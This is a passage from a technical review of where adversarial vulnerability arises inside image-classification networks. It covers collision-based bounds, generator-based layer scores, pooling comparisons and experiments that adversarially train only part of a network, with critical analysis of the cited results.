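The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions the layer responds to. In the example, the only such direction is (1, 10)/√101. The formula gives a colliding budget of 0.20, compared with 1.00 for a layer that keeps both coordinates.

ReLU functions cause collisions in a different way, by turning every negative number into zero. Bhagoji and colleagues illustrate this with the pictures (1, 4) and (9, −5) and a layer that applies a ReLU to each coordinate. Without the ReLU, the Euclidean colliding budget would be half the distance between the pictures, or 6.02. With it, a budget of 5 is enough. The first picture moves to (4, 0) and the second to (4, −5), and the layer maps both to (4, 0). The attacker doesn't need to change the second picture's −5, because the ReLU already turns it into zero.

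The colliding budget is a distance between images rather than representations, so it can be compared across layers of different sizes. Rescaling single channels doesn't create or remove collisions, so the budget also avoids the perturbation-to-signal ratio's sensitivity to such rescaling.

### From collisions to a limit on accuracy

To extend the analysis from single pairs to a whole data set, Bhagoji and colleagues build a conflict graph. Each labelled picture is a point, and a line joins two pictures of different classes if their colliding budget is no larger than the attacker's. For a given layer and budget, the graph shows which pairs of pictures no later layer can protect at the same time.

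Let qᵤ be the lowest probability that a classifier gives to the correct class of u, over all perturbations within the budget. If u and v collide, the classifier sees the same representation for both, and the probabilities it gives to the two classes add up to 1. So for every line in the graph,

qᵤ + qᵥ ≤ 1

With two classes, these are the only constraints apart from each q lying between 0 and 1. For any set of values that satisfies them, the proof constructs a classifier that achieves those values. For each representation, the classifier gives class A the highest q among the class A pictures that an attacker could turn into that representation, and gives class B the remaining probability. Any class B picture that an attacker could turn into the same representation collides with all of those class A pictures, so the constraints guarantee that the remaining probability is at least that picture's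 q.

The best possible robust accuracy is the highest average q that satisfies the constraints. If every picture has equal weight, a standard result in graph theory gives this maximum as 1 − M/n, where n is the number of pictures and M is the size of the largest set of collisions in which no picture appears twice. A raw count of collisions would be misleading because the limit also depends on how they overlap. Among four pictures, two separate collisions allow an accuracy of at most 50%. Three collisions that all involve the same picture allow 75%, because the classifier can get that picture wrong and still classify the other three robustly.

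Researchers calculated limits that apply to every classifier for input images before they did so for single layers. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, calculated the minimum loss under attack for two classes. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, extended the limit to other losses, gave an efficient algorithm to compute it, and found that robust training methods fell short of the best possible result at larger attack budgets. The 2023 paper extended this work to account for frozen layers between the image and the rest of the classifier.

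A low limit proves that the layers up to that point have done damage that no later layer can repair, but a high limit does not show that a robust classifier can be trained on top of them. The classifier in the proof only has to handle the pictures in the graph, and it may be far too irregular for a real network to learn. With more than two classes, the pairwise constraints can also be too loose. If three pictures from three different classes all collide at the same point, their q values can sum to at most 1, but the pairwise constraints would allow 1.5.

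### Measured collisions on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

No formula gives the colliding budget once a network contains ReLUs. A purpose-built search was far more effective at finding collisions than an adapted version of the APGD attack. The search relies on a ReLU network being linear within any region where no ReLU switches on or off. It starts from the midpoint of the two pictures, where a collision is certain, and uses convex optimisation to find the collision with the smallest budget in that region. If the solution lies on a boundary that both pictures could cross to reduce the budget further, the search moves to the neighbouring region and repeats.

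The search always ends, but it may stop at a collision that is not the smallest. In that case it overstates the colliding budget and may miss a line in the graph. A missing line removes a constraint, so the computed limit can be too lenient for the layer but never too strict.

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to two-class problems from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Their main network was fully connected, with hidden layers of 300 and 200 units. They expressed each limit as a lower bound on the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability given to the correct class. A higher bound therefore means a worse layer. With two equally common classes, a bound of ln 2, or 0.69, means that no classifier could do better than giving both classes even odds. They tested Euclidean budgets from 2 to 6. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, with pixel values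 from 0 to 1, these budgets allow a shift of 18/255 to 55/255 per pixel.

The first linear layer raised the bound in both naturally and robustly trained networks. It reduces 784 numbers to 300, so it ignores at least 484 independent directions. The first ReLU raised the bound significantly further. The second linear layer added little, which Bhagoji and colleagues attribute to its size in this network. The second ReLU had a measurable effect, mainly in the naturally trained network. Making the layers two or four times narrower raised the bounds.

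In this network, much of the irreparable loss occurs early. But the order of the layers affects how much of the loss is attributed to each one. If two layers discard the same direction, the first produces all the resulting collisions, even though the second would have done the same damage in its place. So the second linear layer's small contribution doesn't show that its weights are harmless.

Adversarial training reduced the loss of information without changing the number of units. After the first linear layer, the naturally trained networks had the worst bounds, and larger training budgets generally gave better ones. The added benefit shrank as the budget grew, and in some cases a layer trained with a larger budget did worse than one trained with a smaller budget. The formula for linear layers suggests how training can help. A layer with 300 outputs must ignore many directions, but training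 can make these the directions in which pictures of different classes hardly differ. TRADES produced a markedly different first linear layer from ordinary adversarial training, though the difference had largely disappeared by the second ReLU.

### Why wide layers escape blame

Bhagoji and colleagues got a different result with a convolutional network. Its first layer has 20 filters, each producing a map almost as large as the input image. The linear part of this layer did not raise the bound at all.

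Under this definition, a layer that gives different outputs for all different inputs (an injective function) counts as perfectly robust. For such a layer, f(u + δ) = f(v + δ′) only when the two attacked pictures are identical, so the colliding budget stays at half the distance between the original pictures u and v.

A standard ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 takes in 3,072 numbers and produces 65,536 after its first convolution. Its four stages end with 65,536, 32,768, 16,384 and 8,192 numbers. The average pooling before the final linear layer is the first step that makes the representation smaller than the image, reducing it to 512 numbers. Earlier layers can still lose information despite their size, because 64 identical filters would keep little more than one, and each ReLU discards something. But even if half of the 65,536 values were zero, the rest would still be more than ten times as many as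 the numbers in the image.

The bound on robust accuracy for an injective layer explains almost nothing about real failures. Such a layer gives two images the same output only if the images are identical. Two photographs of different classes rarely agree to within 16/255 at every pixel, so they can rarely be made identical by changing each within the usual budget of 8/255. The bound is therefore near 100%, yet an undefended network that begins with an injective layer has a robust accuracy of about zero.

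A small change to a layer can also stop it from counting as discarding information, even if the change makes little practical difference. Leaky ReLU replaces negative values with a small fraction of themselves instead of with zero. If that fraction is 0.01, the −5 in the earlier example becomes −0.05, which could easily have little effect on later layers. But the function is now injective, so the colliding budget rises from 5 back to 6.02. Similarly, a direction that a linear layer multiplies by a billionth counts as fully preserved, because the formula depends only on whether the layer responds to a direction, not on how strongly.

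### A random projection after the layer

Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*, point out that the original method attributes all vulnerability to the layers that reduce the number of dimensions, and so does not measure the separate contributions of the others. To address this, they place a random linear projection after the layer being tested. The projection replaces the layer's many outputs with a smaller number of random weighted sums, and the colliding budget then applies to those sums. They report that this gives non-trivial information about how well each representation suits a robust classifier.

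The two pictures from the small case show why a projection can distinguish injective layers. One layer leaves both coordinates unchanged, and the other multiplies the second coordinate by ten. Both have a colliding budget of 1. We then replace each layer's output with a single number, p₁ times the first value plus p₂ times the second. The table gives the new colliding budgets for four choices of p₁ and p₂.

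| Projection weights (p₁, p₂) | Both coordinates unchanged | Second coordinate multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| (3, 1) | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| (1, −1) | 0.45 | 0 |
| (1, −10) | 0 | 0.09 |

In the first three rows, the layer that amplifies the second coordinate does worse. The two pictures differ mainly in their first coordinate, so amplifying the second increases an attacker's influence over the sum more than it increases the difference between the classes. In the last row that layer does better, because this projection happens to give both unamplified pictures the same value. A fair comparison therefore needs many draws of the projection, since a single one can mislead.

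The number of sums also matters. Suppose a linear layer treats all n directions of the input equally, and a random projection reduces its output to m < n sums. The projected layer then responds to a random set of m directions, and the Euclidean colliding budget falls to about √(m/n) of its original value. Keeping 768 sums for a CIFAR-10 picture would halve it. If m were at least n, the projection would almost certainly lose no information, and the original problem would return.

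If the layer instead stretches some directions more than others, the random sums depend mostly on the stretched ones. The colliding budget rises above √(m/n) for pictures that differ mainly in those directions and falls below it for pictures that differ mainly in others. The projected score thus measures whether a layer stretches most the differences between classes or other differences that an attacker can exploit.

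After the projection, however, a collision no longer proves that the layer has lost information, because the projection may have lost it instead. The resulting limit holds for classifiers that receive only the random sums, whereas a real later layer can use weights chosen to keep the classes apart. The score therefore describes how easily a later layer could use the information, so it is closer to a linear probe than to the original bound. It also depends on the relative scale of the channels, as the table shows, so an equivalent network with rescaled channels could receive different scores.

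### Turning each representation back into a picture

An earlier method estimates the information lost at each layer with a generative network instead of a proof. In *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020) train a separate generator for each layer to produce a picture from that layer's representation. Each generator is trained to make pictures realistic enough that a second network can't distinguish them from real training pictures, and to make the classifier give each new picture the same label as the original.

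The generator therefore keeps what the classifier needs and can drop the rest. In a network trained to classify faces by gender, a woman's hat gradually became hair in the pictures generated from successive layers, and a microphone in front of a man's face disappeared. For attacked faces, mainly local features such as eyes and noses changed in the pictures from early layers, while hair and background changed in those from deeper layers. On MNIST, the generated digits moved step by step towards the wrong class. For example, an attacked 0 turned into a 6 that reused most of the original strokes.

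To get a number for each layer, Zheng and colleagues generate a picture from the layer's representation of each attacked image and feed it back into the full classifier. Accᵢ is the share of these generated pictures that the classifier labels correctly. The vulnerability score of layer i is the accuracy lost since the previous layer:

Vulᵢ = Accᵢ₋₁ − Accᵢ

For the first layer, the formula uses 100% as the starting value. The rationale is that a realistic assessment should carry over the damage up to layer i but not the part of the perturbation that only affects later layers.

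The experiment used two copies of an MNIST classifier with four convolutional and three fully connected layers. One copy had standard training, and the other had a fast form of adversarial training with the TRADES loss. Both were attacked with 40 steps of PGD at a perturbation budget of 0.3 of the pixel range.

| Layer | Natural training: accuracy (%) | Natural training: points lost | Adversarial training: accuracy (%) | Adversarial training: points lost |
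|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 52.6 | 47.4 | 95.1 | 4.9 |
| Convolution 2 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 94.0 | 1.1 |
| Convolution 3 | 21.6 | 4.7 | 93.9 | 0.1 |
| Convolution 4 | 9.9 | 11.7 | 92.6 | 1.3 |
| Fully connected 1 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 90.1 | 2.5 |
| Fully connected 2 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 90.0 | 0.1 |
| Fully connected 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 89.5 | 0.5 |

In the naturally trained network, the first two layers account for 73.7 of the 96.5 points lost. Adversarial training cut the total loss to 10.5 points, but the first layer's share stayed just under half. The second convolution's share fell from 27% to 10%, while the first fully connected layer's share rose from 6% to 24%.

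These figures seem to conflict with those of Fort and Lakshminarayanan, whose probes on the early layers of a ResNet-152 still identified the right class for most attacked images. The difference in attack budget explains at least some of the discrepancy, since 0.3 of the range is almost ten times 8/255. The data, the networks and the methods of reading the layers also differed.

### Whether the layer or the generator loses the information

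A generated picture may be wrong because the layer lost the class or because the generator failed to recover it. The negative score in the last row implies that accuracy rose at that layer, which couldn't happen if the score measured only lost information. This shows that the generators make errors. Zheng and colleagues attribute the negative score to a mismatch between the distributions of generated and real pictures.

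The first layer's 47.4 points are especially doubtful because its representation passes through a compression network before reaching the generator. This network has three convolutions, three average poolings and a fully connected layer, which makes it about as deep as some classifiers, and it has no special protection against attacks. If it reacts to the perturbation as the classifier's later layers do, the method will attribute damage to the first layer that actually happens afterwards. The reward for matching the classifier's label makes this more likely, because it pushes the compression network and the generator to behave like those later layers.

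The compression networks also become simpler with depth. Those for the second and third layers have two convolutions each, and those for the fourth layer onwards have only a fully connected layer. A difference in accuracy between successive layers may therefore partly reflect a change of compression network.

The adversarially trained network's first layer lost only 4.9 points, so a compression network and generator of this design can recover the right digit when the representation is still close to a clean one. This is a limited check, because they may do much worse with the naturally trained network. Siddiqui and Breuel's maps suggest that attacks on that network can create representations unlike any that clean pictures produce.

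To check this directly, researchers could train the same kind of generator on the raw pixels and test it on the attacked pictures. No layer has processed those pictures yet, so any accuracy lost would come from the generator. If this baseline accuracy were 60% instead of the assumed 100%, the first layer's score would fall from 47.4 points to 7.4. The later layers' scores would stay the same, so the second convolution would become the most vulnerable layer in the table.

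Accuracy measured with the generators can also overstate how much information a layer preserves. The attacks targeted the classifier's output, and attacks targeting the generated picture might reduce accuracy further. Unlike the limit from the conflict graph, these accuracies are neither an upper nor a lower bound on what a better decoder could recover.

### The role of pooling

Zheng and colleagues identify four layers as more vulnerable than the rest: the first, second and fourth convolutions and the first fully connected layer. They suggest that the first convolution and the first fully connected layer lose information because they change the format of the representation. The second and fourth convolutions include max pooling over 2 × 2 patches, which keeps the largest of four values and discards the other three. Under attack, the position of the largest value changed in 40.9% of cases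 at the first pooling step and 18.1% at the second, so the attack often changed which value the network kept.

The first convolution has the highest score, at 47.4 points. Bhagoji and colleagues found that the linear part of the first convolution in their own MNIST network caused no additional collisions. Unless the ReLU after it discards a lot of information, the score is more likely to reflect information that became hard to read than information that was lost.

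Max pooling and average pooling both discard information, because each turns four numbers into one. Zheng and colleagues argue that average pooling retains more because all four values affect the result. But neither kind is always better at keeping different patches apart. Suppose an attacker can change each value in either patch by up to ε. The patches (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 0) have the same maximum, so max pooling gives them the same output without any attack, while average pooling keeps them apart until ε reaches 0.375. For (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0), the attacker can make the outputs equal at ε = 0.5 under max pooling, but at only 0.125 under average pooling. Which is safer depends on whether the classes differ in their strongest values or in their averages.

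Zheng and colleagues compared max and average pooling by adversarially training networks with each. On CIFAR-10 they used the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, with max pooling first and average pooling second. M-PGD is a variant of PGD.

| Attack | MNIST network | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 40 steps (MNIST) or 20 (CIFAR-10) | 89.33 / 91.56 | 46.97 / 48.25 | 53.08 / 54.68 |
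| PGD, 100 steps | 81.98 / 87.48 | 45.69 / 47.09 | 51.65 / 52.59 |
| M-PGD | 89.76 / 92.09 | 47.06 / 48.91 | 53.94 / 55.47 |
| FGSM | 95.62 / 95.72 | 50.46 / 51.64 | 57.63 / 59.92 |

Average pooling did better in all twelve comparisons. The gains on CIFAR-10 were between 0.94 and 2.29 points. Differences between training runs might explain part of gains this small, and Zheng and colleagues give no error bars. The largest gain, 5.50 points, came on MNIST with 100 steps of PGD. Accuracy there was still falling as the number of steps grew, so a stronger attack such as AutoAttack could change the gap.

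The test also can't show that retained information caused the improvement. Max pooling sends the gradient back only to the largest value in a patch, while average pooling sends it to all four values. Switching between them therefore changes how every earlier layer learns, as well as what the pooling step discards.

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers* (2025) presents a theoretical analysis in which larger feature maps before average pooling can help a network resist perturbations, but the same does not hold for max pooling. Averaging n unrelated disturbances reduces their typical size by a factor of about √n, so a larger map can cancel more of them. An attacker who pushes every value in the map in the same direction avoids this cancellation, so the benefit depends on how closely the earlier layers let the attacker align the disturbances.

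## Which layers must be trained against attacks for the network to resist them?

After a feature collision, no later layer can recover the right class. But the wide early layers of an image classifier rarely cause collisions within the usual attack budget, so later layers could often recover the class in principle. To test whether they can learn to do this in practice, researchers train only one part of a network against attacks.

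### How partial adversarial training works

The experimenter cuts a trained network at some layer, freezes one side and retrains the other from new random weights. The experiment has eight versions, because the first training and the retraining can each be natural (on clean pictures) or adversarial, and the retrained side can be the early or the late one. Four versions use different training on the two sides. The other four use the same training on both and serve as controls.

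Frozen layers can still change slightly. Bakiskan and colleagues let the stored batch normalisation averages in these layers update, because attacked pictures produce different activations from clean ones and fixed averages would have hampered the retraining.

### Natural retraining from the output end

In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* (2019), Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues started with adversarially trained WideResNet-32-10 networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They divided each network into 17 blocks, erased the last block's weights and retrained that block on clean images. They then repeated this with the last two blocks, the last three, and so on.

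Before retraining, the networks had 45.84% and 22.76% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. Retraining only the final layers on unattacked data did not reduce their robust accuracy, and retraining the last batch normalisation and linear layers raised it slightly. As retraining extended to earlier layers, robust accuracy dropped suddenly. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes mainly from the features the network computes before its last layers.

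These features also keep some of their robustness on new classes. When Shafahi and colleagues froze the CIFAR-100 network and trained only a new final layer on clean CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy was 17.70%, compared with 0.00% for a naturally trained CIFAR-100 network in the same test. Training all layers on attacked CIFAR-10 images gave a much higher 45.84%.

Adding naturally trained layers can also make a network appear robust when it isn't. Shafahi and colleagues added fully connected layers to a frozen, naturally trained ImageNet network and trained them on clean CIFAR-100 images. No part of the network was trained against attacks, yet with five hidden layers it had 6.61% robust accuracy under PGD. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, its accuracy was 0.00%. The added layers fitted the training images so well that the loss became almost flat, which left PGD with little gradient to follow.

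Adding extra layers on top of a robust ImageNet network did not reduce robustness even under the Carlini–Wagner attack, so the main conclusion still holds. The two retraining studies described next measured robustness only with PGD, so some of their figures for networks with naturally retrained late layers may be too high.

### Retraining whole modules

Siddiqui and Breuel retrained VGG-11, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, starting from either the input end or the output end. They divided each ResNet into six modules: the first convolution, the four residual stages and the final classifier. When they retrained against attacks on CIFAR-10, half of each batch was clean images, which helped preserve accuracy on clean images. They tested the retrained networks with 200 steps of PGD.

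On CIFAR-10, the networks resisted attacks only if their early modules had been trained on adversarial images, either initially or during retraining. Retraining only the late modules on such images was not enough. Retraining just the first two modules of an adversarially trained network on clean images removed its robustness but hardly changed its clean accuracy.

Siddiqui and Breuel then varied how many of ResNet-18's early layers were trained against attacks, one layer at a time. Robustness rose most with the first layer, kept rising as more were added, and levelled off after the seventh. By my count, those seven layers hold only about 3% of the weights in a standard ResNet-18.

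Splitting the network at a single point cannot show whether some mixture of early and late modules would do as well. Siddiqui and Breuel therefore retrained every combination of modules in ResNet-18. For each module, they compared the median accuracy of the combinations that included it with the median of those that did not. Median accuracy was lower when the early modules lacked adversarial training.

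However, a median can fail to reveal modules that work only together. Suppose a network with six modules resists attacks only if three particular modules are all robust. Of the 32 combinations that include a given one of these three, only eight also include the other two, so the median would be the same with or without that module, even though the network needs it. The drop that Siddiqui and Breuel observed is therefore good evidence that the early modules matter, but the absence of a drop for other modules would not rule out that they contribute too.

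Later modules mattered more on larger pictures. This was true on Imagenette and more so on the full ImageNet, where the second, third and fourth residual stages also had a large effect. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest this is because objects in larger pictures cover more pixels, so the network needs deeper layers to take in a whole object. For ImageNet, they also point out that most of the weights lie in the later modules.

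The CIFAR-10 experiment used the same ResNet-50 design, in which the later modules also hold most of the weights, so the second explanation works only if ImageNet requires a larger number of robust weights than the early modules contain. The ImageNet experiment also used a smaller budget, a single-step attack during training and no clean images in the retraining, so image size may not be the only reason for the difference.

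### Resetting layers without retraining them

Resetting layers is a simpler test that requires no retraining. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) took trained networks and reset one layer at a time to its initial random weights. They call a layer critical if resetting it ruins the network's accuracy and ambient if resetting it makes almost no difference.

In a fully connected network on MNIST, only the first layer was critical. VGG networks showed a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, with sensitive early layers and insensitive late ones. In ResNets, the critical layers were spread through the network, and each stage behaved somewhat like a small VGG. How far a layer's weights moved during training did not clearly predict whether the layer was critical.

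Layers that are ambient one at a time can be critical as a group, so the effects of resetting single layers can't simply be added up. Resetting a single residual block raised the error of a ResNet-152 on CIFAR-10 from 8.54% to 8.74% on average, but resetting all the ambient blocks together badly damaged the network. Zhang and colleagues could reset about half the layers at once only by choosing them carefully, such as every other block.

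Siddiqui and Breuel applied the same test to adversarial images. The early layers of a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 were highly sensitive to resetting, whereas resetting an early layer of a naturally trained one tended to raise its accuracy under attack. They take this as evidence that vulnerability arises in the early layers and that training creates it.

The rise in robust accuracy is hard to interpret without the network's clean accuracy. A network that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same class is right 10% of the time, even under attack. An undefended network scores close to zero under attack, so a reset that destroys its ability to classify can raise its robust accuracy to 10%. Only robust accuracy well above 10%, with reasonable clean accuracy, would show that the reset removed a vulnerability.

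*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method on a ResNet-50. The method returns the early layers to their weights from partway through training, then continues training with a much lower learning rate for those layers. Accuracy on ImageNet pictures with noise, blur and similar damage rose from 39.2% to 43.1%. Freezing the early layers partway through training gave 42.5%. These results support the idea that natural training can make early layers less stable as it goes on, but the tests used ordinary damage to pictures, not attacks.

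### A cut at every layer

Bakiskan and colleagues tested all eight versions of partial adversarial training on a ResNet and a VGG, moving the cut one layer at a time. The table gives the ResNet's robust accuracy, in per cent, for the four versions that mix natural and adversarial training. The first column gives the number of convolutions before the cut, not counting those in shortcuts. With adversarial training throughout, the ResNet scored 48.38%.

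| Convolutions before the cut | Robust early layers frozen, late layers retrained naturally | Natural late layers frozen, early layers retrained adversarially | Natural early layers frozen, late layers retrained adversarially | Robust late layers frozen, early layers retrained naturally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 9.33 | 47.11 | 13.87 |
| 5 | 1.43 | 13.58 | 43.10 | 0.21 |
| 7 | 6.86 | 26.72 | 24.50 | 0.02 |
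| 9 | 12.47 | 29.83 | 17.45 | 0.00 |
| 13 | 29.34 | 45.81 | Training failed | 0.05 |
| 17 | 45.05 | 49.08 | Training failed | 0.00 |

Robust early layers alone add little accuracy under attack when the later layers are retrained on unperturbed data. Accuracy under attack stays near zero until the robust layers make up roughly the first quarter of the network. Bakiskan and colleagues argue that accuracy is a poor measure in this range because it ignores how wrong a prediction is. With two classes, a network that gives the wrong class a probability of 51% is counted as wrong, just like one that gives it 99%. They therefore also compared the cross-entropy loss under attack, which rises with the network's confidence in the wrong label.

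The loss begins to fall much sooner, from 38.1 when all layers are natural to 19.8 when the first five convolutions are robust, 10.7 with nine, 6.8 with 13 and 2.3 with all 17. The fall is roughly exponential, and Bakiskan and colleagues conclude that the first few layers play a major role in reducing the loss.

In an exponential fall, however, each layer reduces the loss by a similar proportion. The first five convolutions multiply it by 0.52, the next four by 0.54, the next four by 0.63 and the last four by 0.34. The early layers produce most of the absolute fall only because the loss starts high. The last four convolutions reduce the loss by the largest proportion, and the first five contribute least to accuracy.

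The loss also depends on the scale of the class scores. When a network is confidently wrong, its loss is close to the gap between the highest score and the correct class's score. Halving every score would roughly halve a loss of 38 without correcting any predictions. So the loss curve is evidence that the early layers contribute, but it can't establish how much.

When the early layers are natural and frozen, the late layers can compensate up to a point. With five natural convolutions, the network reaches 43.10%. With nine, it reaches 17.45%, and with slightly more, training fails and the network guesses at random. In the VGG, training fails once the first four of its 13 convolutions are natural and frozen. Bakiskan and colleagues suggest that after this many natural layers, the disturbance is too large for the later layers to learn from, which fits their measurements of the perturbation-to-signal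 ratio.

Suitable late weights may exist even though training didn't find them. Training started from random weights and used attacks at the full budget throughout. If the network can't classify any attacked picture at first, training may never find a way to improve it. Raising the attack budget gradually would test whether the difficulty lies in the frozen features or in the training.

Each experiment was run only once, so the controls help show how much a result can vary. In one VGG control, Bakiskan and colleagues took a network that was already robust throughout and retrained the first four convolutions and the start of the next layer against attacks. Robust accuracy dropped to 38.32%, compared with 42.15% when the cut was one layer earlier. Differences of a few percentage points between neighbouring cuts therefore mean little, but the differences between the columns of the table are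 much larger.

### Layers have to fit their neighbours

The third and fourth columns of results both describe networks with naturally trained early layers and adversarially trained late layers. When the early layers are the first five convolutions, the first network has 43.10% robust accuracy and the second has 0.21%. They differ in which layers were trained last. In the first network, the late layers were trained last and learned to work with the natural early layers. In the second, the late layers had learned to use robust features, but natural retraining of the early layers then replaced those features.

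The first convolution shows the same effect on its own. When it is trained naturally and everything after it is trained against attacks, robust accuracy is 47.11%, almost the same as in the fully robust network. When it is retrained naturally while everything after it stays frozen, robust accuracy falls to 13.87%. Evidently, a network can be robust without a first convolution that learned from attacks, but only if the later layers suit that convolution.

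The claim that early adversarial training is necessary does not hold for the first five convolutions in the ResNet of Bakiskan and colleagues, because later layers can largely make up for them. The claim is more plausible if "early" includes more of the network. When the first seven convolutions are trained naturally, robust accuracy is about half that of the fully robust network. Retraining only those seven against attacks also recovers about half.

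Frozen late layers in turn restrict retrained early layers, which must both resist the attack and produce features the late layers can use. When Bakiskan and colleagues retrained the first five convolutions of the natural ResNet against attacks, its accuracy on clean pictures fell from 94.53% to 16.98%. The 13.58% robust accuracy in the table is therefore barely better than guessing, and is little evidence of how robust those five layers could be with late layers that suited them.

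The same restriction may explain a result that seems to contradict Siddiqui and Breuel. In *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training*, Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images, then erased chosen stages and retrained them against attacks with the rest frozen. Retraining only the first stage reduced both clean and robust accuracy, while retraining later stages caused a milder decline.

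Gowda and colleagues conclude that later layers have more capacity to learn from attacked pictures when the early features stay fixed. Naturally trained early layers could still be harmful, since a stage can matter a great deal and still be too small to repair the network on its own. But the finding counts against a general rule that retraining the early layers is enough. The number of layers needed seems to depend on the network. In the VGG of Bakiskan and colleagues, retraining the first seven of 13 convolutions gave 39.34%, close to the 42.46% of the fully robust network, while their ResNet needed more.

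### Groups of unequal size

The second half of a network's layers usually contains more weights than the first, because later convolutions usually have more channels. These approximate numbers are calculated from the design of a standard ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10.

| Part of the network | Weights | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 1,728 | 0.02% |
| First residual stage | 147,000 | 1.3% |
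| Second residual stage | 524,000 | 4.7% |
| Third residual stage | 2,097,000 | 18.8% |
| Fourth residual stage | 8,389,000 | 75.1% |
| Final linear layer | 5,130 | 0.05% |

Size alone might explain any advantage the late layers showed after retraining. This is a reasonable objection to the comparison by Gowda and colleagues, where the fourth stage had nearly 60 times as many weights as the first. It also applies to the 43.10% that Bakiskan and colleagues obtained with naturally trained early layers, because almost 99% of the weights were in the adversarially trained layers.

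The imbalance is reversed in the experiments that remove robustness. Natural retraining of the first convolution alone reduced robust accuracy to 13.87%, while natural retraining of the whole fourth stage and the final layer, which together have almost 5,000 times as many weights, left it at 29.34%. Size therefore can't explain why retraining the first convolution did more damage.

Bakiskan and colleagues also retrained one layer at a time, which reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it. In the robust ResNet, natural retraining of any one convolution left robust accuracy between 13.40% and 24.73% in the first stage, and between 32.56% and 39.17% in the fourth. Every convolution mattered to some extent, and the early ones generally mattered more.

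In the reverse experiment, retraining a single layer of a natural ResNet against attacks left robust accuracy below 10%, whichever layer was retrained. However, one badly matched layer can destroy a robust network's robustness. Breaking a robust network will therefore tend to make many layers look important, while trying to repair a natural network will make no layer look sufficient by itself.

### The theory of semirobustness

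Craig, Andle and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness*, tried to prove when a robust early part is enough. Write Fⱼ for the first j layers. They call Fⱼ semirobust at level γ if there is some function G, which reads a label from the output of Fⱼ, such that

E[ min over δ of y · G(Fⱼ(x + δ)) ] ≥ γ

E is the average over labelled pictures, and δ ranges over the perturbations within the budget. Suppose there are two classes, and the label y and G's output are each either −1 or +1. The product is then 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If G withstands every attack on 75% of pictures, the average is 0.75 − 0.25, so γ can be as high as 0.5.

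The definition requires only that a suitable reader exists, and the later layers of the actual network may read the same features quite differently. Craig and colleagues therefore add a condition on how strongly each later layer depends on the one before it. They measure this dependence by mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Within each class, the average mutual information between successive layers must be at least some threshold ρⱼ.

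Under their main theorem, the later layers are semirobust if the first a layers are semirobust at level γₐ and every later layer meets the conditions. The later layers' level is then at most γₐ plus the sum of the thresholds. Because this is only an upper limit, the theorem does not guarantee any particular amount of robustness.

The theorem also needs a second condition, which does most of the work. Let hⱼ be the output of layer j for an attacked picture and Gⱼ its reader. There must be a constant Uⱼ for which

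E[ p(hⱼ₋₁, hⱼ | y) / ( p(hⱼ₋₁ | y) · p(hⱼ | y) ) ] ≤ Uⱼ

E[ y · ( Gⱼ(hⱼ) − Gⱼ₋₁(hⱼ₋₁) ) ] ≥ 1 + Uⱼ

Here p stands for probability density. The second line requires each layer to improve the reading of attacked pictures over the previous layer by at least 1 + Uⱼ, which comes close to assuming the result.

With labels of −1 and +1, the requirement is impossible to meet. The average in the first line is at least 1, and it equals 1 when the two layers are independent within each class. Uⱼ is therefore at least 1, so the reading must improve by at least 2. An improvement of 2 requires the earlier reader to be always wrong and the later one always right, but the earlier layers are supposed to be robust already. If the readers are allowed to return scores of any size, multiplying the later scores by a large number can meet the requirement without changing any labels.

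A strong dependency can't replace this condition, as the two-layer network from the first section shows. Its inputs are (1, 0.1) in class A and (−1, −0.1) in class B, and the attack budget is 0.25. After layer 1, a reader that uses only the first coordinate classifies both inputs correctly under every attack, so layer 1 is semirobust at the highest possible level. Layer 2 depends entirely on layer 1's output, but it adds the two coordinates, which makes the inputs collide at a budget of 0.18. Since this is within the attack budget, no reader after layer 2 can classify both inputs correctly under every attack.

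Layer 2 is also linear, so the example contradicts the paper's further claim that a last layer made of linear combinations of semirobust layers is itself semirobust. The proof assumes that the last layer has the same weights as the reader used to establish the earlier layers' robustness. In the example, the reader gives the second coordinate no weight, while layer 2 gives it full weight.

Craig and colleagues tested the theory on ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10. They trained each network naturally and then continued with adversarial training. They combined the resulting robust early layers with the late layers saved after natural training, and measured robust accuracy. They then froze the early layers and trained the late ones against attacks for up to ten epochs. The table shows robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD.

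| Network | Number of late layers | Fully adversarial training | With natural late layers | After adversarial retraining of the late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 38.5 | 29.8 | 36.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 12 | 38.5 | 16.9 | 33.7 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 4 | 43.2 | 34.5 | 42.8 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 12 | 43.2 | 30.3 | 41.4 |

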